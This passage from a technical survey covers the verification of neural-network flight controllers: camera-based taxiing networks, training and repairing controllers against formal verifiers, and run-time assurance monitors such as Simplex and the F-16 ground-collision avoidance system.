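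The proof also assumes that the controller updates its steering once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) tried other rates in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. They could verify 90% of the cells at one update a second, 76% at ten and none at 100. Updating more often normally improves steering, so this decline comes from the method of proof, which adds error at every update.

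They also modelled a controller that reacts continuously. In each cell, they replaced the combined network with a linear formula and an allowance for its error, which let them verify 83% of the cells. This result isn't fully proved, because they estimated the allowance from samples. When they tried to confirm the allowance with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, the tools could not determine whether it held in about 80% of the cells.

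### World models with physical inputs

The two extra numbers in the generator have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether a proof that covers values from −0.8 to 0.8 also covers a cloudy morning. Akinwande and colleagues address this with a stochastic world model, an image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. A range for each input then corresponds to a range of real conditions, which engineers could compare with the operational design domain.

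On taxiing images kept out of training, their model's typical pixel error was 21% lower than that of the earlier generator of about the same size. They tested their verification procedure on a car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. They didn't repeat the taxiing proof, because others had already verified that benchmark.

With an older image generator and greyscale images, the procedure settled all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in 3,464. The previous best method had left 38% undecided. With the new world model and colour images, the procedure settled about 82% in 550 hours of GPU time and had not yet fully analysed most of the rest. All the images came from simulators, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the world model to the camera it replaces.

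### Replacing the camera with error probabilities

Generating images may be unnecessary, because the controller uses only the network's two estimates. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. To build the table, they sorted the positions in 11,108 images from Boeing into five bands and the headings into three, then counted how often the network reported each band for each true band. For example, when the aircraft was heading straight, the network correctly reported this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. It reported a left heading in 30.4% and a right heading in 2.1%.

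These probabilities, combined with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, form a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in an error.

1. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The errors in position and heading together give a 26.6% chance of an unnecessary right turn.
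2. The aircraft is now right of the centre and heading right. The chance that the estimates cause another right turn is 3.7%, and in this model that turns the aircraft too far.
3. The chance of this path is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

The model is too coarse for the 1% to be read as a failure rate for the real aircraft, since one turn moves the aircraft a whole band sideways. The method's advantage is that it works regardless of the size of the network or the complexity of the images.

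In exchange, Păsăreanu and colleagues have to assume that the images are representative and that their distribution never changes. Their chain also assumes that the error at each step is independent of the last. If the network is wrong 30% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability of five wrong answers in a row is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If the errors come from a shadow that stays in view, the probability could be close to 30%.

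Persistent errors are also harder to correct. The steering law used by Katz and colleagues is

steering angle = −0.74 × position − 0.44 × heading,

with the position in metres and the angles in degrees. Random errors in the heading estimate partly cancel out. With a constant error of c degrees, however, the aircraft settles where 0.74 × position + 0.44c = 0, which is 0.59c metres from the centreline. The average size of TaxiNet's heading errors in the Boeing images was 7.86 degrees. If an error of that size persisted, this steering law would keep the aircraft 4.7 metres off the centreline.

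Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark ones. The network identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two periods of 20 steps each, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the centreline and heading straight.

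| Light in the two periods | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled calculation treats the light as changing at random from one step to the next. Its result of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

If the order of bright and dark periods is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting state that still holds after every period in which no error occurs. If the probability of an error in each period is then at most ε, the probability of at least one error over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, the probability over ten periods is at most 9.6%, whatever the order. But the method needs a complete list of environmental conditions and representative images for each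 one.

Akinwande and colleagues also let the light change at every step, but their worst-case proofs require safety for every possible sequence, including an unbroken run of dark images. Letting the light change this freely can make a proof fail unnecessarily, but the proof still covers persistent errors.

### Checking the model against reality

Engineers usually estimate the parameters in a model of an aircraft's motion from flight data, a process called system identification. A test pilot flies set manoeuvres, and a fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce the recorded motion. The remaining differences between the modelled and recorded motion indicate how large the disturbance set E should be.

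Conformance testing then checks whether recorded behaviour stays within what the model allows. If a flight falls outside, engineers can enlarge E until the model includes it. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use the term conformant synthesis for this idea of adding a disturbance to an idealised model to cover the real behaviour. They applied it to their linear formulas, using the combined network in place of the real system.

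Suppose the upward acceleration in 300 recorded climbs was always between 7.1 and 9.2 ft/s². A model that allows 7 to 9.5 ft/s² covers all of them, but the next climb could still reach only 6 ft/s², perhaps because the day is hot and the aircraft is fully loaded. Even if future climbs resemble the recorded ones, 300 climbs within the model's range show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one climb in a hundred will fall outside it.

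A model can also match reality in one respect and not in another, as MonoRace's simulator did with lap times and crash rates.

For cameras, Peper and colleagues propose a way to test whether a perception model still applies in a new environment.

1. Use the original data to compute a range for each error probability instead of a single value.
2. Prove that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β, whichever values in those ranges are correct.
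3. Collect data in the new environment, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error probabilities fall within the ranges.

The method guarantees, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. The tests used an artificial navigation task and a standard simulated problem in which a car has to get up a hill, so there is no evidence yet from aircraft.

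The TaxiNet network was correct on 4,748 of 7,035 images, which gives a 95% range of about 66.4% to 68.6% for its probability of a correct answer. If it is correct on the same share of images at a new airport, the calculated probability that its accuracy there is within this range is only about 11% after 40 images and about 70% after 2,000.

A model has many such probabilities, and some states rarely occur in the data. Peper and colleagues found the lowest confidence over all states too sensitive to these gaps, so they recommend the median. But the median can be high even if the model is wrong for nearly half the states, and those might include the states near the edge of the runway. Their theorem for new environments is meant for the more conservative calculation, which uses the lowest confidence.

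Monitors can check some assumptions during operation. The simplest monitors compare a measured quantity, such as an intruder's rate of climb or the time since the last update, with its limit in the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a monitor that checks the activity inside TaxiNet for patterns associated with large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%, so almost a quarter of the headings for accepted images were still wrong.

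When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, the system would give up in about three of every 100 million attempts. But ten pictures taken in quick succession probably show the same shadow, so the real rate could be much higher. Run-time assurance covers what the aircraft should do after the system gives up.

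A monitor must also detect a violation early enough for the aircraft to respond. If an intruder starts to climb too fast two seconds before the aircraft meet, the monitor can detect the violation, but our aircraft can no longer gain 100 feet. The proof would have to account for the time needed to detect the violation and respond to it.

Monitors and tests also cover only conditions that somebody thought to measure or record. Fremont and colleagues discovered the problem with crossing runways because another runway happened to cross the one they simulated. If it hadn't, neither the failure search nor any training or validation images taken there would have included a crossing, and the search, training and validation results could still have been consistent with one another.

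## Verifying after training compared with verifying during training

A verifier can prove properties of a reinforcement-learned controller even if training did not involve verification. The methods in the previous sections need only the finished network and a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, so the proof does not depend on how the network's weights were learned. In practice, many controllers trained this way fail verification. Training optimises for a high average reward, which a controller can achieve even if it reaches unsafe states in rare cases, and nothing in training keeps the network easy to analyse. The verifier then finds a real violation, returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

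Engineers can respond by bringing the verifier into the training or by repairing the finished controller.

### A collision avoidance controller that mostly failed

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University verified a controller after it had been trained by reinforcement learning. They reduced collision avoidance to a two-dimensional game in which two aircraft start a fixed distance apart and fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed. At each step, both choose a vertical acceleration. One aircraft, the intruder, tries to intercept the other, which has to avoid it while changing altitude as little as possible.

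Our aircraft can accelerate at up to 0.2 pixels per second squared and the intruder at up to 0.15. If the limits were equal, the intruder could match every manoeuvre. Even with the higher limit, if both aircraft start level and the intruder follows at full acceleration, they separate at only 0.05 pixels per second squared, a quarter of the acceleration possible against an intruder that flies straight on. Our aircraft therefore needs twice as long to reach any given separation.

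The group trained the controller with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units. Each unit leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips values outside that range to the nearer limit, so the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network.

The proof resembles the control envelopes described earlier. In most states the next command doesn't matter, because the aircraft can still escape at the next step whatever it does now. Genin and colleagues call a state critical if the aircraft can escape only by choosing a suitable acceleration at this step. A network that chooses a suitable acceleration in every critical state avoids all collisions in the game.

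1. Divide the possible relative altitudes, relative vertical speeds and times to horizontal conflict into 23.2 million small cubes.
2. Keep the cubes that are critical. There are about 185,000 of them, or 0.8%.
3. For each one, compute limits on the safe acceleration. The true limits are curved functions, so replace them with constants that err on the side of caution.
4. Use Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to search the cube for a state in which the network breaks these limits.

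Z3 proved only 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, or about 12%. It found a counterexample in more than 90% of the rest, so the main problem was the controller, not a slow solver. Some of these counterexamples may violate the cautious constant but not the true limit. They also assume that the intruder then flies as dangerously as it can, which is a much harsher test than ordinary traffic.

In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9% entered a critical cube. This may explain why training left so many faults. If critical decisions seldom came up in training, mistakes in them would have reduced the average reward only slightly, although safety depends almost entirely on those decisions. The result is also discouraging because the game is so simple, with no sensor errors, turns or changes of horizontal speed, and the network is far smaller than the ACAS Xu networks.

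### Using the reachable set as the training signal

In *Verification in the Loop* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed design-while-verify, a method that uses the reachable set instead of the reward. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the method on another system in *Design-while-Verify* (2022). The controller has to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one.

1. Start with random numbers in the controller and compute the reachable set.
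2. Score the set for safety. If it overlaps the unsafe region, the score is minus the size of the overlap. Otherwise it is the distance between the two. A second score measures the overlap with the goal, or minus the distance to it.
3. Change the controller's numbers θ by a small amount p in one direction and then in the other, and compute both reachable sets. The slope of a score d is roughly (d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p.
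4. Move θ in the direction that improves the scores. Repeat until the set avoids the unsafe region and touches the goal, or until a limit on the number of iterations.
5. Divide the starting states into pieces, and keep each piece whose reachable set lies entirely inside the goal at some moment.

The last step is necessary because a reachable set can touch the goal even if the controller misses it from most starting states. The safety proof covers all the starting states, but the proof of reaching the goal covers only the pieces that remain.

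Suppose our aircraft starts between 0 and 50 feet above an intruder in level flight and climbs at θ feet per second, and that it must be at least 100 feet above the intruder after 4 seconds. With θ = 20, the reachable set at that moment is [80, 130], which overlaps the NMAC zone by 20 feet, so the safety score is −20. With θ = 19 it is −24, and with θ = 21 it is −16. The slope is (−16 + 24)/2 = 4, so each extra foot per second removes 4 feet of overlap. Raising θ from 20 to 25 gives the set [100, 150], and the proof succeeds.

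The score also penalises over-approximation, so training favours controllers that are safe and whose reachable sets stay small enough to prove it.

Wang and colleagues compared design-while-verify with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SVG, which learns using a model, and DDPG, which learns by trial and error alone. They simulated each controller from 500 random starting states and then tried to verify it. For design-while-verify, the table gives the range over different scores and verification tools.

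| System | Training | Iterations | Safe in simulation | Reached the goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | SVG | 401 | 91% | 91% | Unsafe |
| | DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | Unknown |
| | Design-while-verify | 62–64 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
| Oscillator | SVG | 388 | 98.2% | 98.2% | Unsafe |
| | DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | Unknown |
| | Design-while-verify | 9–12 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
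| Artificial system with three variables | SVG | 295 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
| | DDPG | 9,000 | 96% | 3.6% | Unsafe |
| | Design-while-verify | 6–42 | 100% | 100% | Proved |

One of the six conventional results is a proof, so verification after training can succeed, but on these systems the odds were poor.

The iteration counts make design-while-verify look faster than it is, because every iteration runs a verifier. On the oscillator, an iteration took 516 seconds with one tool and 72 with another. A tighter computation of the reachable set reduced the number of iterations from about nine to seven, but each took 780 seconds instead of 516, so the total time rose from about 77 minutes to 91.

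Larger networks would make this worse. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 adjustable numbers, so testing each one separately in step 3 would take 26,000 verifier runs per iteration. Changing many numbers at once takes fewer runs but gives a rougher estimate of the slope. The systems in the table have only two or three state variables, and the car's controller is a simple linear formula instead of a network. The starting regions are also small. The oscillator's is a square with sides of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the goal. Even on systems like these, the method can fail to find a safe controller when one exists, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

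### Retraining on counterexamples

A verifier can also find individual failures to use in the next round of training. Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*. They used a barrier certificate, a function B for which the system must never cross the boundary B = 0 from the inside.

1. Choose B before training, and check that at every point of its boundary some command would keep the system inside.
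2. Train the network on a list of states, with a penalty wherever its command makes B rise.
3. Use a solver called dReal to search the whole boundary for a state in which B does not fall.
4. Add that state to the list and train again. If there is no such state, the controller is safe for unlimited time.

One of the penalties is

(1 + max(0, Ḃ))²ᵏ − 1,

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes and k is a whole number, chosen so that the penalty outweighs the ordinary cost of poor performance. The penalty is zero whenever B falls. Training minimises the worst cost on the list instead of the average, which discourages the optimiser from fixing a new failure by bringing back an old one.

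The first step rules out certificates that no controller could satisfy. Suppose the boundary is a circle, the controller can push the system only sideways, and the height grows by itself. The system will leave through the top of the circle no matter how the controller is trained.

The procedure took two to four rounds and 10 to 22 seconds for a car following a path, which has two state variables. It took 37 to 47 rounds and up to 29 minutes for an artificial system with three variables, and 35 rounds and 15 minutes for balancing a bicycle. The networks had between 41 and 161 parameters. The procedure failed on a system with four state variables, a pole balancing on a moving cart, because dReal's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report how much the penalty reduced performance.

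This method keeps B fixed, whereas joint training adjusts the controller and the certificate together, which avoids having to guess a good certificate in advance. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, cite Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft work as an example of joint training. They point out that this approach replaces reasoning about many steps with reasoning about one, but moves the computational difficulty into checking the certificate. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of training alone still leaves the proof until the end.

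### Training towards a property

Property-driven training doesn't run a verifier, so it takes less computation than verifying during training. It turns the required property into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, and searches near the training examples for inputs where the penalty is large. The search can miss violations, so the controller still has to be verified after training.

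*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) tries this on a simulated drone a few centimetres across. The drone is shaped like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, steers by shifting its centre of mass, and has to glide down along a straight line. Its network has only 11 hidden units and learned by imitating a conventional controller, without reinforcement learning.

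The first property requires the network to pitch the drone down whenever the drone is more than y* above the line, and the second requires it to pitch up whenever the drone is more than y* below. A smaller y* means a stronger guarantee. Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest y* they could prove after ordinary training, after adversarial training (which penalises sharp changes in the output near each example), and after property-driven training with two ways of turning a logical property into a penalty.

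| Property | Ordinary | Adversarial | Property-driven (DL2) | Property-driven (Gödel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when above the line | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Pitch up when below the line | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The property-driven networks were trained with y* = 2, so the proved guarantee was much weaker than the target. Horizontal positions in the study ranged from about 0.5 to 42 in the same units, so even a band of 27 is very wide. Kessler and colleagues call bands of this width useless for real applications. A third property, that the drone should steer only gently when close to the line, failed for every network they tested.

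Closed-loop verification gave a better result for adversarial training. CORA proved that the adversarially trained controller brought the drone within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but could not prove the same for the ordinary controller. The proof covered a range of starting heights, with the other five state variables fixed at exact values. Wider ranges of starting states made the reachable sets grow uncontrollably, and some computations took more than eight hours. Kessler and colleagues caution that one network may simply have learned to fly better than the other. They had expected adversarial training to reduce accuracy somewhat, but they did not match the networks for accuracy before comparing them.

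The drone's equations of motion contain far more nonlinear terms than those in the closed-loop competition, and the team had to simplify them before CORA could handle them. A proof can therefore be hard even when the network is tiny, and although better training can help, it doesn't simplify the equations.

### Repairing a finished controller

Repair is a middle course in which engineers train the controller without a verifier and then change only the parts that make the proof fail. Those parts are hard to find because the command that caused a collision may have come long before it. In the head-on encounter from the earlier sections, our aircraft has to start climbing 5.6 seconds before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. If the network starts the climb only 3 seconds before, changing its advice in those last 3 seconds is too late, so the repair has to change its earlier advice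 not to climb.

Kresse and colleagues automate this search in a method called ReachECO. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each cell, much like Bak and Tran's rounded networks. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that consist of small lookup tables but learn by gradient descent, as neural networks do.

1. Compute the reachable set step by step until some box leads to an unsafe state.
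2. Try other commands in that box. If none is safe, go back one update and look for a command there that allows safe choices at both steps. Keep going back until the search succeeds or reaches the start.
3. Collect the requirements from all the failures, and use a solver to choose one command per cell that satisfies them together, staying close to the original controller where possible. If two failures need different commands in the same cell, go further back for one of them.
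4. Resume the reachability computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The method also records states where it has shown that no command can avoid disaster, so it doesn't search them again. It always stops, and any controller it reports as repaired comes with a proof. If the search tries every available command, it finds a repair whenever one exists within the verifier's approximations.

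Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on controllers trained by reinforcement learning for cruise control, spacecraft docking and driving a car around obstacles. None of the tests involved an aircraft in flight. The table gives the docking and obstacle results, with the share of 1,000 simulated runs that were safe before the repair.

| Controller | Safe before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
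|---|---|---|---|
| Docking 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 min |
| Docking 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 min |
| Docking 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 min |
| Car with obstacles | 100% | 39 | 42 s |

The second docking controller is another reinforcement-learned controller that passed verification without a verifier in its training, and it needed no repair. But its division into cells made the proof much easier. The docking controller from the closed-loop competition, a conventional network, remains unverified.

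The 3,309 cells make up less than 0.001% of the third docking controller's cells. Repair did not reduce the average reward of any docking controller. For the car, it is unclear whether the 39 changes prevented rare collisions that the simulations had missed or were needed only because the verifier was too conservative. Some of the changed cells lie where the simulated car almost never goes.

The cruise control test compares repair with retraining. When given the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO took 2 seconds to produce a controller that was proved safe, and changed about 8% of the original controller's behaviour. Without that set, it took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures also led to a proof, in 25 seconds, but changed about 97% of the behaviour. Continuing reinforcement learning with a safety term in the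 reward produced no proof, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every simulation. ReachECO's repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

Its search requires a lot of computation when the mistake lies many steps back. In the larger cruise control test, it had to look at least 11 updates ahead, which was feasible only because Kresse and colleagues limited it to full braking or gave it the set of hopeless states. A collision avoidance system that chooses one of five advisories each second would face a similar problem if the warning had to come 10 or 20 seconds earlier.

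### The price of an easier proof

Training with a verifier produced proofs where ordinary reinforcement learning usually didn't, but only on systems with two or three state variables. The verifier must run many times during training, which strongly favors a small network and a simple model. Manganaris and colleagues describe a wider conflict, in which the growing complexity that makes learned robots useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

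A controller can also fit the errors of its model. Design-while-verify stops as soon as the proof succeeds, which may leave no margin. In the worked example, it stopped at a climb rate of exactly 25 feet per second. If the real aircraft climbs at only 24, it ends as little as 96 feet above the intruder, which is an NMAC. Engineers can allow for such errors by including them in the model. If the actual climb may be 10% weaker than commanded, training has to continue until θ is about 27.8.

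Errors in the verifier pose a similar problem, because the more candidates a training loop tries, the more likely it is to find one that the verifier wrongly passes. Suppose a faulty verifier passes one unsafe controller in a thousand. The chance of a false proof is 0.1% when it checks a single unsafe controller. If a training loop tries up to 100 unsafe controllers and stops when one passes, the chance of a false proof is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, assuming the errors are independent.

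Verifying a controller after training reduces the risk of selecting a false proof, because the design doesn't depend on the tool or model used to check it. This independence is valuable for certification, which requires people other than the developers to do much of the checking for the most critical aviation software. But the independence is lost if the controller fails and the engineers retrain it until it passes the same tool's checks. The tool's results then shape the design, as they do in verification during training, and the same risk returns.

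Engineers could combine the two approaches. They would train or repair the controller using one verifier and a simple model, then freeze it and check it with a different verifier and a more detailed model. The final proof would be easier than for a network trained without a verifier, and a mistake in the first verifier or model would be less likely to go unnoticed. If the final check fails and the engineers use its counterexamples to retrain the controller, the second verifier becomes part of the design process, and they need a new independent check.

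## Checking a learned controller's commands in flight

Engineers finish all the proofs described so far before takeoff. Run-time assurance leaves the learned controller unverified and checks its commands during the flight. A trusted monitor has to switch control to a trusted backup before the aircraft enters a situation it can't escape.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that with run-time assurance, the safety proof doesn't get harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the learned controller.

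### Keeping an escape open

Each check has four steps.

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the aircraft would be in at the next check if it followed that command.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from there.
4. If so, the aircraft follows the proposed command. If not, the backup takes over now, while it can still succeed.

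Suppose an aircraft is 500 feet above flat ground and descending at 80 feet per second. The backup levels off with an upward acceleration of 8 ft/s², which takes 10 seconds and loses 80²/(2 × 8) = 400 feet. The monitor checks once a second, and the learned controller keeps issuing commands to continue the descent.

At 500 feet, another second of descent would bring the aircraft to 420 feet. The backup would still work from there, so the monitor accepts the command. At 420 feet, another second would bring the aircraft to 340 feet, which is too low for the backup to prevent a crash, so the backup takes over at 420 feet and levels off at 20 feet. A monitor that only checked for a crash within the next second would have accepted both commands.

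This design is known as Simplex. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its rule, in slightly different notation, as

u_act = u_des if next(x, u_des) ∈ S, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here x is the current state, u_des is the learned controller's command, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command the aircraft follows. S is the set of states the monitor permits.

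The monitor is sound only if the backup succeeds from every state in S. Hobbs and colleagues make this precise by requiring the backup to keep the aircraft within its safety limits for T seconds and bring it to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. A multicopter might hover, and an aeroplane might circle in clear air. If b(x, t) is the state after t seconds under the backup, A the set of states within the limits and H the set of holding states, then

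S = { x : b(x, t) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and b(x, T) ∈ H }.

An aircraft that starts in S never leaves it, because an accepted command leads to another state in S and the backup stays inside S. S is therefore an invariant, like those used earlier for flights of any length. The argument holds only if the aircraft also stays within the limits between checks, which the rule above does not test. If wind or a weak engine could change the outcome, every possible next state must be in S.

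Engineers can compute S before the flight, or the monitor can simulate the backup's path during it. Computing S in advance becomes infeasible for complicated aircraft, and usually gives a smaller region than necessary. Simulating in flight works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction gets less accurate the longer the escape takes. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a simulation usually checks only sample points along the path, so strictly speaking it doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe between them.

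### Switching or correcting

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces it completely. Near the edge of S, control can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to latch the backup, so that it stays in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition for release.

The monitor can instead change the command as little as possible, using a control barrier function. This is a barrier function B, zero or negative in the safe set as before, for which some available command always keeps the aircraft inside. The filter solves

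u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ −αB(x),

where f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under command u, and α is a positive number chosen by the designer. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state the same constraint in a more general form, with the opposite sign for B. Well inside the safe set, −αB(x) is large and B may rise quickly. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may rise, and at zero it may not rise at all.

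In the example, let y be the height and w the rate of descent. The backup needs w²/16 feet, so B = w²/16 − y, and the constraint works out as

a ≥ 8(1 − ατ),

where a is the upward acceleration and τ is how many more seconds the aircraft could go on descending before the backup would be too late. At 500 feet, τ = 100/80 = 1.25 seconds. With α = 0.5, the filter replaces "continue the descent" with a gentle upward acceleration of 3 ft/s². The Simplex monitor does nothing at this height, but applies the full 8 ft/s² a second later. The correction is smoother but starts earlier, 2 seconds before the last possible moment. The guarantee also assumes that the filter updates continuously, so a filter that updates at intervals needs some extra margin.

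Minimal correction suits commands that can vary smoothly. A system like ACAS Xu chooses from five advisories, so the monitor would have to rule out the unsafe ones and use the network's highest-ranked advisory among the rest. Researchers often call such a monitor a shield, though in reinforcement learning the word can mean any run-time assurance, especially during training.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

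The best-documented example of run-time assurance on aircraft guards against mistakes by a human pilot rather than a neural network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. According to NASA, it entered the F-16 fleet in 2014–15 and the F-35 fleet in late 2019, and had saved nine lives by then or soon afterwards.

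In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem odd for a safety system.

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not make the aircraft uncontrollable. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when equipment it depends on has failed.
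2. **Do not interfere.** The system must not activate during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off, and then it would not prevent any collisions.

To find out how late the system could activate, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an activation less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could still clear the ground was not a nuisance. The filter in the example above would fail this test because it starts correcting 2 seconds before that moment. Raising α to 0.67 would reduce the 2 seconds to 1.5.

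The F-16 can wait this long because it pulls 5 g to recover, which leaves about 4 g to stop the descent once the wings are level. At that acceleration, the aircraft in the example would need about 25 feet to level off instead of 400.

Light aircraft have much less pull available for an automatic escape, because certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. A study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), describes a prototype that flew 53 sorties, or 61.3 hours. The prototype avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its software. Early data suggested that choosing among several escape paths could partly make up for the weaker pull.

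LeClair and colleagues distinguish nuisance activations, which come too early but for a predictable reason, from erroneous ones, which result from a fault such as a wrong terrain map. They propose a goal of at most one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains. For errors that create a risk of collision, they propose a limit of one per 10,000 hours around airports and one per 100,000 hours en route. These figures are not FAA policy.

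Even one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours may be many compared with the number of real emergencies. According to FAA guidance, small single-engine aircraft have about one fatal accident in poor visibility per 10,000 hours. If all of these were collisions with terrain, a system that just met the nuisance goal would still activate needlessly about ten times for every accident it could prevent.

### Monitors around learned controllers

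The safety rules that limit AI agents on the X-62A make it safer to test a new agent on a full-size jet, but they also make a successful flight harder to interpret. An agent that never reached its limits and one that needed correcting every minute might both complete the 27 intercepts that Lockheed Martin reported. Judging the agent itself would require knowing how often the rules took effect and why.

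Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends embedding a learned component in a run-time assurance architecture because engineers cannot otherwise guarantee that it has no unintended functions. TaxiNet, the network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, seems a good candidate because its backup could simply apply the brakes, but it is difficult to decide when to brake. The TaxiNet monitor described earlier aborts after rejecting ten camera images in a row. At one image per second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees off course would move 8.7 metres sideways before the monitor aborted. Braking at 2 m/s² would add 1.1 metres.

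A sound monitor for this case would have to compare the aircraft's position with the edge of the runway and brake while there was still room to stop. It would also need to get that position from something other than the camera, because it is supposed to guard against errors in the network's camera-based estimate.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested a monitor on a reinforcement-learned throttle controller for a simulated F-16. In their aircraft model, only airspeed and an engine power state vary. Everything else is fixed at straight and level flight, so the model can't represent a stall, a turn or a collision. The requirement, written in signal temporal logic, is that the airspeed stay within a few per cent of its target during the last seconds of a one-minute run.

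The monitor predicts the airspeed up to 0.6 seconds ahead, with an error range calibrated to contain the true value 70% of the time at each step. It then looks for a throttle setting that meets the requirement throughout that range. The following results are from 20 runs of the hardest test, which included noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed.

| Controller | Runs that met the requirement |
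|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 12 |
| With a limit on how fast the throttle can change | 15 |
| With the monitor | 19 |

The difference between 15 and 19 could easily be due to chance. The monitor also has no verified backup. If no throttle setting meets the requirement, it uses the one that comes closest. The study is evidence that monitoring can improve speed control in difficult conditions, but it doesn't establish that a learned controller could fly an F-16 safely.

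Aviation already has an industry standard for run-time assurance, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, is intended for use in certifying uncrewed aircraft or approving their operations, though following it does not by itself get an aircraft approved. ASTM's examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. Developers use the standard to derive requirements for their own monitor, switch and backup, which they then have to verify.

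### Checking a certificate during the flight

Some monitors need a barrier function that is itself a neural network, which may be too large to verify in advance. Henzinger and colleagues check the barrier function during operation, only in states the vehicle could soon reach. This takes far less computation because a vehicle visits only a tiny part of its state space.

The method was tested on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier had not finished checking a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons after two hours. The run-time monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the 100 milliseconds between commands. It needs only the limits on the commands the controller can give, not access to the controller itself.

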